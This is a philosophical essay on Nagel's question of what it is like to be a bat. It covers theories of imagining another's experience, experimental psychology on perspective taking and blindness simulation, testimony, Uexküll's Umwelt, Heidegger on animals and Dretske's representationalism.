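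Velleman adds that someone imagining being a bat would only be pretending to think of the bat as "me". When he imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz, he has to decide that his image shows Napoleon's view. A memory requires no such decision, because its notional subject is whoever had the experience it comes from. If one of Velleman's memories really came from Napoleon, he would be thinking of Napoleon as "me" without pretence, though he still would not be Napoleon.

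If a zoologist turned into a bat and back again and kept images from the bat's experience, those images would give her a first-person link to it, whether or not she and the bat were the same individual. A zoologist who has only her imagination has no such link. She can decide that her image is about a bat, but that doesn't make it accurate.

### Imagining what it feels like

D'Ambrosio and Stoljar discuss the example of the swimmers in *Vendler's Puzzle about Imagination*. "Imagine swimming" and "imagine yourself swimming" seem to have the same grammar, since you are the swimmer in both, but only the second lets you picture the scene from the cliff. They propose that imagining something from the inside is imagining what it feels like, and imagining it from the outside is imagining what it looks like.

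D'Ambrosio and Stoljar explain this by saying that a noun can stand for a question. To know the capital of Mongolia is to know *what* the capital of Mongolia is, and to imagine a royal wedding is to imagine what it was like. Imagining swimming means imagining an event, and what an event of this sort is like usually means what it feels like. Imagining yourself swimming can instead mean imagining an object, namely yourself as a swimmer. We usually imagine objects by imagining how they look, though D'Ambrosio and Stoljar accept that a community of blind people might not.

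Their account distinguishes three roles, and this distinction is its most useful part for Nagel's purposes. Stoljar's account of "what it is like" already separated the individual who acts from the one the action affects, and theirs adds the individual who does the imagining. When Sally imagines getting home late, she may fill all three roles. If a neighbour imagines how it feels to Sally's mother when Sally gets home late, a different person fills each role. In Nagel's first attempt, where he imagines having webbed arms, he fills all three. In the attempt he wanted to make, he does the imagining, while a bat does the hunting and has the experience.

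We can imagine being a bat without imagining being any particular bat. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar point out that we can likewise imagine how Sally's lateness feels to a neighbour without having a specific neighbour in mind. This fits Nagel's idea that a point of view is a type.

Their account also raises the question of whether we can imagine what something feels like and be wrong about it. They adopt a theory of phrases like "what it feels like" on which anyone who imagines how something feels must imagine a *true* answer to the question of how it feels. On this theory, someone who gets sonar completely wrong has not imagined what it feels like to hunt by sonar. They add that one could use a looser definition. That would suit Nagel better, since he thinks a conception can be wrong.

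### Someone else's toothache

Nagel had already dealt with the worry that any experience we imagine must be our own. At the end of his eleventh note, he says that solipsism results if we misunderstand sympathetic imagination "as if it worked like perceptual imagination". Solipsism here is the view that we can't imagine any experiences but our own.

Suppose a man wants to imagine his sister's toothache, and he thinks all imagination is perceptual. He imagines a tree by putting himself in a state like seeing one, so he supposes he must imagine a toothache by putting himself in a state like perceiving one. But the only toothaches he could perceive by feeling are his own. He concludes that he can imagine only his own, and begins to wonder what it could mean to say that his sister has one.

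In sympathetic imagination, the imagined pain is a likeness of a toothache. He mistakenly treats it as a way of observing one. If he hums a tune that his sister is humming in the next room, he makes the sound himself, but he can still be imitating her humming. Similarly, he can put himself in a state that resembles her pain and think of the pain as hers. Nagel says that we can sympathetically imagine another person's mental states as well as our own.

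People can make a similar mistake about seeing. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that no one perceives, because anyone who tries will picture it as someone would see it. Williams answers that a theatre audience may watch a murderer who is unseen by anyone in the story. The audience sees him from a certain side but is not in the world of the play. Likewise, a person can picture a tree from one side without imagining that anyone is standing there. In another example, from Philosophy Talk's *Am I in Everything I Imagine?*, we can imagine that all animals have gone extinct without adding ourselves to the scene as survivors who believe it.

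Berkeley and the man with the sister both mistake a feature of how they imagine for part of what they imagine. Fernández (2023), in *Imagining oneself being someone else*, describes what we imagine more exactly. According to Fernández, when a man remembers a headache of his own in order to imagine being his sister with a headache, he imagines that if she had a headache, it would be for her as this experience is for him. This requires only that the two people's experiences be alike, not that the brother and sister be the same person, and he may be wrong about the likeness.

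Someone who imagines another person's headache by remembering his own is probably not far wrong. If he remembers shouting in a tunnel and takes the echo to be like a bat's perception of a moth, he may be hopelessly wrong. But he has still imagined the bat's experience, however inaccurately, and not himself in place of the bat. So the first worry about the words "for him", that the experience will always belong to the imaginer, rests on a mistake. The other worry, that a human mind may not be able to produce anything like the bat's experience, remains.

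### Goldie against empathy

Differences in minds can also make it hard for people with the same senses to imagine being each other. Bailey's *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination* quotes Adam Smith's 1759 account of sympathising with a man who has lost his only son. Smith says he considers what he would suffer "if I was really you", changing "persons and characters" as well as circumstances, rather than what he would suffer with his own character and profession. Psychologists have since run experiments that ask people to imagine one or the other.

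The British philosopher Peter Goldie argued in "Anti-Empathy" (2011) that we can't do what Smith describes. As Bailey summarises his view in *Book Symposium*, we can imagine being ourselves in another person's position, but not being someone else. Maibom explains Goldie's reasons in *Imagining Being Someone Else*. We would have to represent the other person's background beliefs, moods, attitudes and traits, and there are far too many of them. Even if we could represent them all, we would have to keep them consciously in mind, whereas in the other person they operate in the background.

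To a shy woman standing outside a party, every group in the room looks closed and every laugh might be at her expense. Her shyness shapes how she sees the room without her having to reason that she is shy and will therefore find the party difficult. A confident man who tries to imagine being her has to keep reminding himself that he is supposed to be shy, because her shyness is a fact he knows about her and doesn't shape how he sees the room.

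The difference matters most when she has to decide whether to go in. *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*, a blog essay with the same title as Bailey's chapter, quotes Goldie's complaint that empathy cannot work with a "full-blooded notion of first-personal agency". The woman has to make up her mind, and she may go in despite her shyness. The man can work out what a shy person would do, but then he is only predicting her decision. If he makes the decision himself, it will reflect his own confidence. Slaby (2014) makes the related point that people who try to empathise in this demanding way risk imposing their own agency on the other person.

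Goldie was writing about people, but his point about what stays in the background also applies to sonar. A bat presumably just perceives a moth as close, without reasoning from the delay of the echo, whereas a zoologist who calculates the moth's distance uses that delay as a premise. His point about decisions may matter less here, since we have little reason to think that a bat deliberates about whether to chase a moth the way the woman deliberates about the party.

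### Replies to Goldie

Maibom replies that Goldie has mistaken the purpose of taking someone's perspective, which is to understand them, and that becoming them would not help. In the film *The Element of Crime*, a detective identifies with a serial killer so thoroughly that he takes over from him. Maibom observes that as the detective grows more like the killer, he understands the killer's motives less, perhaps because the killer's traits have become part of his own psychology and he no longer notices them. She thinks we should stop choosing between imagining ourselves in another's situation and imagining being the other person. In her view, we usually meet "somewhere in the middle", where we can still make sense of the other person but also notice reactions unlike our own.

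This is a good defence of trying to take other people's perspectives, but it largely accepts Goldie's claim that we can't adopt them completely. It also helps more with friends than with bats. We may understand a friend's reasons by getting halfway to their perspective. But Nagel wanted to know the specific character of a bat's sonar experience, and an experience halfway between sonar and human hearing might be like neither.

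In later work, Maibom questions whether perspectives belong to individuals. As she explains in *The Space Between*, people take an agent's perspective on their own actions, an observer's perspective on other people's, and an interactor's perspective when they deal with someone directly. In *Book Symposium*, Roelofs contrasts this with Goldie's assumption that there are as many perspectives as people. If Maibom is right, the confident man can get closer to the shy woman's perspective by thinking about the party as something *he* has to walk into, even if he can't reproduce her whole personality. Maibom's perspectives are types, as Nagel's points of view are, but the types are different. A man and a bat might both perceive things as agents and still have very different senses.

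Other replies involve the person whose perspective we are trying to take. In response to Goldie's earlier arguments, Coeckelbergh (2007) suggests in *Who needs empathy?* that people who give and receive care can shift perspectives *mutually*. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Hayakawa and Miyahara point out that we often come to share someone's perspective by listening to her. The confident man could ask the shy woman how the room looks to her, and she could correct him, so he would no longer have to build her view entirely from a list of her traits. A bat can't correct our attempts to imagine its perspective in this way.

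Bailey challenges the claim that the imaginer has to keep the other person's traits in mind, but first she explains why differences in character are an obstacle. Julia Langkau had suggested that someone who is bored by ice hockey can imagine loving it by borrowing the feeling from a sport she does love. Bailey imagines a gentle person who loves rhythmic gymnastics for its grace, and a pugnacious one who loves hockey for the shoving. The gymnastics fan can borrow her own excitement, but it is excitement about grace, and hockey doesn't have the kind of grace she admires. She could imagine the players stopping to wave ribbons, but that would ruin the game for the hockey fan. She may imagine the right thrill and still be unable to see why anyone would feel it about hockey.

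But Bailey also notices that people don't always see things in their usual way. Just after a stranger has threatened her, a brave woman may hear every creak in the house as a timid person would. Bailey thinks novels can have a similar effect. In *Madame Bovary*, Flaubert describes a ball by listing the luxuries Emma notices, from the smell of truffles to the candlelight on the silver dish covers. Even a reader with simpler tastes starts to notice them. The prose directs her attention, so she doesn't have to remember that she is supposed to be a woman who loves luxury.

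This is the best reply to Goldie's second reason, because the trait it describes can also work in the background of the imaginer's mind. But its reach is limited. Bailey says we can't suspend our own sensibility just by deciding to. The examples also depend on capacities the person already has. The brave woman can become jumpy because she was always able to feel fear. A novel about a bat might make a reader attend to small movements in the dark, but it could not make her perceive them by sonar if she has no capacity for anything like it.

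Goldie's first reason has some force against imagining a whole personality, but much less against imagining one experience, such as walking into a crowded room. Nicholas Wiltsher draws a similar distinction in another abstract on PhilArchive. He argues that privileged people can grasp the character of particular experiences that disprivileged people have, but not the general character that those experiences share. The zoologist might likewise try to imagine what it is like for a bat to detect a moth, rather than what it is like to be a bat in general. Both of Goldie's reasons concern how closely the imaginer's state can resemble the other's. Because resemblance comes in degrees, these reasons give us grounds to expect mistakes but do not make it senseless to try.

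### The reading that makes sense

If "imagining being a bat" means imagining that one might have been a bat, with nothing else about the bat changed, Williams's argument shows that we don't know what to imagine. If it means becoming like a bat in every respect, anyone who succeeded would no longer be wondering about bats, as the example of the zoologist's year in the laboratory shows. We can coherently imagine having our own human minds in a bat's situation, but Nagel had already done that when he imagined having webbed arms.

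On the more modest reading that fits his question, the zoologist imagines an experience and takes it to resemble the bat's. This counts as an attempt to imagine the *bat's* experience because she is thinking about the bat, and it succeeds to the extent that the two experiences are alike. She does the imagining, but she does not have to include herself in what she imagines.

The zoologist may still find it difficult in practice to keep herself out of what she imagines. Williams describes a man who has spent so long at an exhibition of Bonnard, a painter of women bathing, that he can't picture a bath without a woman in it. When he is asked to imagine an empty bath, he pictures the woman too but leaves her out of his description. Williams thinks it would be "insane" to say that this man can't imagine an empty bath. The zoologist can discount some of her own thoughts and feelings in the same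 way. She may feel sorry for the moth or think of it by its Latin name, but she knows that neither is part of the bat's point of view.

But the man knows what to leave out because he knows what an empty bath is like, whereas the zoologist doesn't know which features of her imagined sonar come from human hearing. Measurements can help her identify some of them. If she imagines a long pause before each echo, as with a shout across a valley, she has good reason to drop the pause when she learns that the true delay is a few thousandths of a second for a nearby moth. But she doesn't learn from the measurements how the moth seems to the bat without that pause.

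## How well people take one another's perspective

People can ask one another which parts of an imagined perspective are wrong, but a zoologist who imagines having sonar can't ask a bat. Nagel put other people and other species on one continuum and expected us to do worse the more another creature differs from us, so taking another person's perspective should be among the easier cases. Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people do this, and in some of them the other person was there to say what she really thought.

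### Her feelings or one's own

In 1997 Batson, Early and Salvarani compared imagining how another person feels (imagine-other) with imagining how one would feel in that person's place (imagine-self). Undergraduates listened to what they believed was a pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers told a third of them to imagine how she felt, a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her place, and a third to stay objective. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) lists 20 people in each group.

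Students who imagined the woman's feelings mainly reported empathic concern, which psychologists measure by asking people how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they feel. Those who imagined themselves in her place reported both concern and distress. The distress could affect what they do next, because a distressed listener can get relief by turning away as well as by helping. Adam Smith's distinction between the two kinds of imagining therefore seems to matter in practice.

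The 1997 experiment had no group that simply listened. McAuliffe and colleagues combined 177 results from 85 papers on such instructions, including some studies that did have such a group. Compared with simply listening, staying objective lowered concern by about 0.45 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. Imagining the other person's feelings raised it by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. So the gap between the "imagine" groups and the objective group probably arises mostly because people who try to stay objective suppress a concern they would otherwise feel. The two "imagine" instructions produced similar levels of concern. The analysis did not cover distress, so it does not test the 1997 finding about that.

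If people feel concern for others without being told to imagine their perspective, moral advice need not begin with imagination. In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts advice to imagine being in another person's place with that of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend their concern for those nearby to people further away.

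None of this shows whether the students understood the woman, because the interview was fake and there were no real feelings for them to get right or wrong.

### Taking a perspective and asking for it

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, measured accuracy in 25 experiments. They first described their tests to 336 online workers. About 68 per cent predicted that people who took the other person's perspective would do better than people given no special instructions, and 16 per cent predicted that they would do worse.

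In the first fifteen experiments, participants named the emotions in photographs of strangers' faces, postures or eyes, told strangers' real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether a stranger on video was lying. Some received no instructions about how to do this, while others had to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person". Across the 1,103 people in these two conditions, those who took the stranger's perspective worked more slowly, scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower and were slightly less confident.

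Instructing people to take another person's perspective did make them less self-centred. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out playing. Knowing about the move can lead participants to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container first. In one experiment, their average estimate was 39 per cent without instructions and 28 per cent when they had imagined themselves in Vicki's position. But a husband who stops assuming that his wife shares his taste in films still has to find out what she likes, and if they do have the same taste, he may guess less accurately than before.

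In the next nine experiments, 825 people predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met. Perspective taking made their predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and made no reliable difference on two others. It also made no reliable difference to their confidence, which was far too high with or without perspective taking. In one experiment, people predicted how their partners would rate 37 activities, such as bowling and washing up. They thought they had got about 24 exactly right, but they had got about 12.

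The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion, on a seven-point scale. Some used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and the partner answered in words without giving a number on the scale.

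| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 | 1.15–1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

People who asked their partner were much more accurate, but only about the statements they had discussed. Those who took their partner's perspective were less accurate on average than those who used any strategy they liked. Neither measure of confidence differed reliably across the groups, although the paper's discussion says that perspective taking increased confidence. People who had just heard the answers felt hardly more confident than people who were guessing.

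People unsurprisingly do better after hearing the answers, which Eyal and colleagues compare to students asking their teacher for the answers to an exam. They also point out that everyone in the comparison groups was already thinking about another person's mind. The experiments therefore show only that a deliberate extra effort adds nothing reliable to the perspective taking people do anyway, probably because it gives them no new information. In a later review, *Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, Epley and Eyal conclude that perspective taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

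Goldie doubted that anyone could adopt another person's whole perspective. These results give his doubt some support, but they also suggest that feedback can help. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, by Payne, Bird and Catmur, builds on earlier evidence that people judge the views of outsiders less accurately than those of their own group and don't notice the difference. In experiments with 142 and 90 people, telling participants how accurate they had been helped with both problems. This fits Kind's idea that people can get better at imagining others with practice, as long as someone can tell them how they did.

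### Half an hour in a blindfold

People can try to put themselves in another person's situation instead of imagining it. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) studied what sighted people learn from simulating blindness. In two experiments, college students chosen at random spent about half an hour blindfolded, pouring water into a glass, sorting coins and finding their way around the psychology building. Other students did the same tasks while able to see, watched videos of the simulation, or only heard an explanation of it. The statistics in Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind* suggest that about 100 students took part in the first experiment and 150 in the second.

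Afterwards, the students estimated how well the average blind person could do various jobs, walk around downtown and live independently. In both experiments, the blindfolded students gave lower estimates than the others. Overall, 52 per cent of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able than the average sighted person to live in their own home, compared with 32 per cent of the other students. The blindfolded students also thought that blind people felt more fear, anger and confusion from day to day, and that they themselves would adjust to blindness more slowly and less completely.

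Silverman explains that a student's first half hour in a blindfold is a poor sample of a blind person's life. Someone who loses her sight has time to learn to use a cane, find people who can help, and turn her attention to things that blindness doesn't affect. Someone blind from birth never goes through the loss. The student also knows that he can take the blindfold off, and he is unlikely to meet an employer who refuses to hire blind people. So a simulation can exaggerate some hardships and miss others.

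The experiments show that the blindfold changed the students' opinions, but we need other evidence to say that it made those opinions less accurate, because the experiments did not compare the students' estimates with what blind people can do. Silverman cites a survey of 500 blind adults whose average satisfaction with life was well above the midpoint of the scale, which would be unlikely if their lives were full of fear and confusion.

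The blindfolded students had more experience of being without sight than the other students, yet they seem to have understood blindness less well, because they took a beginner's difficulties to be typical of blind people. Relevant experience is therefore not enough if we extrapolate from it badly. We could make the same mistake about bats if we judged their sonar by our own first attempts at it, since an adult bat is not a beginner.

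A simulation can also make people more sympathetic without improving their understanding. Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a Day*, had 50 undergraduates simulate low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia in one of their two experiments. Afterwards the students felt warmer towards disabled people, but they also pitied them more and felt no better about interacting with them. Teaching may change the result. Silverman (2017), in *Disability Simulations*, describes a pilot in which therapy students learned to get into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand, using special aids. Afterwards the students thought people with these disabilities felt happier and healthier than they had previously supposed. This is also a change of opinion, so the students' estimates would still need to be checked against what disabled people say.

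### What a correct prediction shows

To score a prediction, researchers need something to compare it with, so they ask about beliefs, preferences and feelings that people can name or rate. Some tests don't involve a real feeling. In the smile test that Eyal and colleagues used, the "genuine" smiles came from models trained to move the muscles involved in genuine smiling.

A person can pass this kind of test without grasping the subjective character of the experience. A man born with no sense of smell might ask his wife about twenty perfumes and then predict her ratings perfectly. He would beat every group in the couples experiment but still have no idea how any of the perfumes smells. Grasping the experience also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. His wife may know exactly how coffee tastes to her sister and wrongly predict that her sister will order it today.

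Another experiment comes closer to Nagel's question. Eyal and colleagues report that Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) asked people to guess how someone felt about a series of emotional pictures. Those who saw the pictures themselves did much better than those who watched a video of the person's face. They could notice their own reaction to a picture and expect the other person's to be similar. We would expect this result if similar creatures can use their own experience to understand each other. But someone who had learned which pictures usually upset people could get the same score without feeling anything. And even two people who give every picture the same rating might have different experiences, a possibility philosophers often discuss in connection with colour.

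We therefore can't tell from these studies where on Nagel's continuum people stop grasping each other's experience. But the studies show that we should not rely on feeling that we have understood. Couples who had lived together for years felt sure they knew each other's opinions even when they were wrong, and someone imagining being a bat has no better reason to trust that feeling.

### Learning from people who have had the experience

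If asking works for opinions, it may also work for experiences, though many philosophers doubt this. Lewis thought that no lesson could teach what a new taste is like, and Paul thinks the same about having a child. In *Communicating your point of view*, Faulkner (2022) tries to explain why we are pessimistic about learning such things from testimony (what other people tell us). Arguably, nobody can find out what giving birth is like just by reading a birth story. Faulkner notes that philosophers have raised similar doubts about taking other people's word on moral and aesthetic matters.

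Yet many people read birth stories. In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath mentions Marlantes's book *What It Is Like to Go to War* and the countless articles and videos people turn to hoping to learn about experiences they haven't had. Cath later traces the puzzle to two plausible ideas. The first is that only someone who has had an experience can know what it is like. The second is that knowing what it is like means knowing the answer to a question, and people can usually tell each other answers.

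To solve the puzzle, Cath draws on recent work about what it takes to know who someone is, or where or what something is. A chapter in Cath (2024) is about testimony and partial knowledge of what an experience is like. Knowledge of other things can be partial too. For example, a visitor who has heard that the post office is somewhere near the river partly knows where it is, and this may be enough for her to find it.

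A war memoir could give its readers partial knowledge of this kind. Suppose a soldier writes that a night patrol is hours of boredom and then a few seconds of terror. His readers have been bored and frightened before, so they can use his description to combine those feelings in the right order and strength. Testimony can thus guide people as they recombine and extrapolate from past experiences to imagine new ones. It can also correct what they imagine, which they can't do for themselves. But pessimists are right that testimony can't supply an element that readers have never experienced, such as a smell unlike any they know.

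Testimony can also help someone who can't imagine the experience at all. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Gilbert and others in which people predicted how they would feel during an event they had not yet experienced. Their predictions were more accurate when they had another person's report of his experience than when they had details of the event itself, though they tended to expect the opposite. This suggests that a woman who wants to know how happy she would be as a mother should listen to other mothers, even if they can't convey what motherhood is like. Paul could reply that having a child may change what the woman cares about, so the result may not apply to her decision about whether to have one.

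Some people hope that technology can convey experiences that words can't. In an October 2025 talk, *Virtual Reality and Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath discussed the claim that virtual reality is the "ultimate empathy machine". Optimists think it can teach people in their living rooms what it is like to be a refugee or homeless, while pessimists find this absurd and dangerous. The blindfold experiments are a reason for caution. A headset might reproduce the sights and sounds of a night on the street very well, but the viewer still knows he will sleep at home.

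### The Epistemic Arrogance argument

Some philosophers object to the attempt to imagine very different lives, whether or not it works. Kind quotes Laurence Thomas, who writes that the last thing a man should say to a woman who has been raped is "I can imagine how you feel." Thomas also says it would be "moral hubris of the worst sort" for someone to think he could grasp a Holocaust survivor's experiences by imagining himself in that role. Iris Marion Young recommends moral humility, which means assuming that we can't see things from another person's perspective and waiting to learn from that person how far our experiences are alike. Young thinks people who assume they already understand are less inclined to listen and become defensive when someone corrects them.

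Kind turns these remarks into what she calls the Epistemic Arrogance argument:

1. Trying to imagine a perspective vastly different from one's own shows a kind of epistemic arrogance.
2. This kind of arrogance is morally problematic.
3. So people should not try to imagine such perspectives.

Kind points out that even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that we shouldn't try, not that we can't succeed. Reading a friend's diary may be wrong, but you would probably learn a lot about her.

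Kind also considers Elizabeth Spelman, who seems to go further. Spelman writes that if she relies only on her imagination to think about another person, she will never come to know that person. Kind tries to build an argument for impossibility from this, but finds that it depends on the claim that the two perspectives are too far apart, not on arrogance. That makes it the "Too Big a Gulf" argument again. Spelman's word "only" also suggests there is some other way to get to know the person.

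On whether we should try to imagine other people's perspectives, Kind thinks that Thomas and Young wrongly treat imagining and listening as alternatives, since a good listener can use what she hears to improve what she imagines. Kind accepts that people should be very careful. Even someone who knows how a grieving friend feels often shouldn't say so, because it turns the conversation towards himself. Understanding a perspective also doesn't give him the same right to speak for it as the person whose perspective it is. If a friend tells you her clever point about politics, she may be annoyed when you make it for her at dinner, however well you have understood it.

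The experiments give both sides some support. Thomas warns against dismissing what people say about their lives because it doesn't match what we have imagined. Silverman describes a preschool aide who did something similar. After trying out a wheelchair to understand a boy in her care who had cerebral palsy, she began helping him with things he had already shown he could do, such as pushing his own chair. The couples who overestimated how well they knew each other also fit Young's worry. But they were just as overconfident when nobody had told them to take their partner's perspective, so the problem may be trusting one's guesses too much rather than trying to imagine. Eyal and colleagues did not test Young's claim that people who think they understand listen less, or include a group that first asked and then deliberately imagined, as Kind recommends.

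Kind adds that the advice to listen counts against the view that very different perspectives are inaccessible to us, since listening would have little point if we could learn nothing about them. This is a good reply for other people's perspectives, but it doesn't help with bats.

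## Seeing the world as another creature sees it

A bat can't tell us how a moth seems to it, but we can watch how the bat responds to the moth. A zoologist who studies bats this way can set aside whether she can imagine being one, and concentrate on a bat's surroundings and what it notices in them. She may still say she is trying to see the world as a bat sees it, which could mean at least three things.

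Someone who wants to see the world as a bat sees it might want to see things from the bat's location. She might want to pick out what the bat picks out and ignore what it ignores. Or she might want things to seem to her as they seem to the bat, so that her experience has the same subjective character as the bat's.

A researcher could fix a tiny camera to a bat's head and watch the film to see a pond from the bat's position as it flew. If she knew from years of experiments what bats respond to, she could use a computer to fade out everything else, leaving only a moth, a few twigs and the surface of the water. If she did this well, she would know where the bat was and what it noticed. But she would still be seeing the moth with her eyes, as a pale shape on a screen. Even a better camera would not record how the moth seemed to the bat when the echoes came back.

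### The tick in its bubble

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll based his approach to animals on asking which things they pick out. *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* (Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2023) recounts how he asked his readers to imagine a meadow full of butterflies, field mice and earthworms, with a soap bubble around each animal. The bubble stands for the animal's *Umwelt*, Uexküll's term for the world as the animal perceives it and acts in it. In ordinary German, the word means "surroundings".

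Uexküll's best-known example is the tick. The female waits on a twig until a mammal passes below. Mammals' skin gives off butyric acid, and the smell of it makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she crawls through the hair to a bare patch of skin and begins to suck. The mammal's colour and voice play no part in this. Uexküll also reported that a tick will bore through an artificial membrane and drink any liquid behind it that is warm enough. So she is looking for something warm to drink rather than for blood or a deer, although in a forest what she finds is nearly always blood. Her Umwelt is very poor compared with ours, but Uexküll thought this served her well, because her goal is clear and little gets in her way.

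Thinking about an animal's Umwelt can help researchers avoid giving it tests suited to ours. Psychologists often study self-recognition by marking an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror. Common octopuses given this test explored the mark with their arms, but they also did so without a mirror, perhaps because they could feel or smell it. Schnell and colleagues point out that cephalopods (octopuses, cuttlefish and squid) recognise one another partly by chemical cues and rarely encounter reflective surfaces. An octopus that fails the test may therefore still have some awareness of itself.

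Calling an Umwelt a "subjective world" can suggest more than the evidence supports. We could draw up the same list of cues for a tick that felt nothing. Schnell and colleagues say researchers have no universally accepted behavioural sign of experience in animals. It can also be hard to decide what belongs in an animal's Umwelt. Zoologists say that bats hunt moths, but the philosopher Kathleen Akins has questioned whether bats perceive objects such as moths at all.

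### Heidegger on stones, lizards and people

In lectures given in the winter of 1929–30, later translated as *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics* (1995), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger asked whether we can transpose ourselves into a stone, an animal or another human being. He drew on Uexküll's biology, but he wanted to know what the answers would tell us about stones, animals and people.

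Heidegger thought that stones, animals and human beings differ in their access to what is around them. A stone has no access to the path it lies on, so he called it "worldless". A lizard basking on a rock has sought the rock out, and will look for it again if we move the lizard away. But it does not know the rock *as* a rock, something it could wonder about or examine. Heidegger suggested that when we say the lizard is lying on a rock, we should cross out the word "rock". Similarly, a blade of grass is only a "beetle-path" to the beetle climbing it. He called animals "poor in world" and human beings "world-forming".

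For Heidegger, transposing ourselves into another being meant "going along with" it in what it is and how it is, not taking its place or acting as if we were it. He insisted that we have to remain ourselves, since otherwise nobody would be left to go along with it. The zoologist who gradually turned into a bat would not have met this condition. In the English translation, going along with a being includes "discovering what it is like to be this being". The translators were working twenty years after Nagel's paper, so the similarity to his wording may come from them.

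Heidegger said that we can't transpose ourselves into a stone, whatever means we have, because the stone has no dealings with anything for us to go along with. He acknowledged that people bring stones to life in myth and art. He considered this a different kind of truth rather than mere illusion, and he set it aside.

Heidegger first said that trying to transpose ourselves into an animal makes sense and that we can only doubt how far we will succeed. He then partly retracted this. A dog lies under the table and runs up the stairs with us, but he doubted that it relates to the table as a table or to the stairs as stairs. He concluded that an animal lets us transpose ourselves into it but refuses to let us go along with it. This is puzzling, since he had just explained transposing ourselves as going along with. Kushita complains in *Transcendental Reinterpretation of Heidegger’s Argument on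 Living Things* that Heidegger never strictly defined either expression. Perhaps he meant that people go along with one another by relating to the same things in the same way. We can follow the dog's movements and see what it wants, but if it doesn't relate to the stairs as stairs, we do not share them with it as we would with a friend.

Heidegger thought the question was superfluous when asked about humans, because to be human is already to be with others, even when nobody else is around. Most of the time people merely go *alongside* one another, and he thought philosophers had mistaken this for a gap that empathy must bridge. This is a good reply to someone who thinks each of us starts out alone and has to work out that other minds exist, but it doesn't show how well we understand those minds. The couples Eyal and colleagues studied often misjudged each other's opinions even after years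 together. Heidegger knew that people often fail to go along with each other, but he treated this as a question about how they live rather than what they know.

Heidegger's view of animals depends partly on experiments with bees. In one that Kushita describes, researchers caught a bee at its feeding place and kept it in a dark box for a few hours. When they released it, it flew off in the wrong direction, and its error matched the angle by which the sun had moved. Heidegger concluded that the bee does not know the hive as a hive or the sun as the sun. In his view, sunlight merely releases a drive to fly at a certain angle. But the experiment shows only that the bee steers by the sun. A sailor with a faulty compass would also set off in the wrong direction, even though he knows what a harbour is.

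Kushita adds that although Heidegger told us to cross out "rock", people can understand living things only through words like this one, and the lizard has none of them. The beetle doesn't have the word "beetle-path" either. The word describes the grass by what the beetle does with it, so it tells us more about the beetle's world than "grass" does, but not how the grass seems to the beetle, if it seems any way at all.

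### A parasite that detects 18°C

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that we could know how things seem to a creature just by knowing what it perceives. He defended this in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), which McIntyre (1999) examines in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*

Dretske argued that a thermometer represents temperature because it has the function of indicating temperature. A long run of readings below zero may also indicate that shops will sell more sweaters, but the thermometer doesn't represent sweater sales, because nobody designed it to indicate them. Evolution can give senses such functions. Dretske then identified the qualities of an experience with the properties it represents things as having.

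Dretske imagined a parasite that attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is at almost exactly 18°C. When the parasite senses a suitable host, it perceives the host as being at 18°C. Dretske argued that if we know what it is for something to be at 18°C, we know how the host "feels" to the parasite. We don't need to look inside the parasite or share its sense, he wrote, because "all you have to know is what temperature is."

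McIntyre sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. The qualities of an experience are the ways things seem in it.
2. The way a thing seems is the way it would be if the experience were accurate.
3. The way it would be if the experience were accurate is the property that the experience represents it as having.
4. So the qualities of an experience are properties that it represents things as having.

McIntyre objects that "the way things seem" is ambiguous. If someone asks how the painter Degas depicted women, we might answer "as dancers", which describes the women, or "impressionistically", which describes how he painted them. Similarly, we can describe either the host as the parasite senses it or the parasite's sensing of the host. The first step in Dretske's argument is uncontroversial only if it is about the sensing, but his conclusion is about the host.

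McIntyre also uses an old example from Berkeley. The same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, although it has only one temperature, so McIntyre argues that the feelings can't be properties of the water. Dretske could reply that the two hands represent the water as having different temperatures, and that at least one of them is wrong. His theory allows for such mistakes, as when a faulty speedometer shows 50 while the car is doing 60.

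Dretske's own concession is harder for him to explain away. He accepts that someone can know what temperature it is without knowing what it is like for a parasite, or even another person, to feel that temperature. Similarly, he says deaf people can learn all about sound waves and still have no idea what hearing is like. Yet he later says that a blind person who knows what movement is may know what it is like to see movement. McIntyre finds these remarks hard to reconcile. The blind person is the more persuasive case, probably because he has felt things move across his skin and so has some relevant experience. Someone deaf from birth may have felt a drum vibrate, but that is further from hearing a tune.

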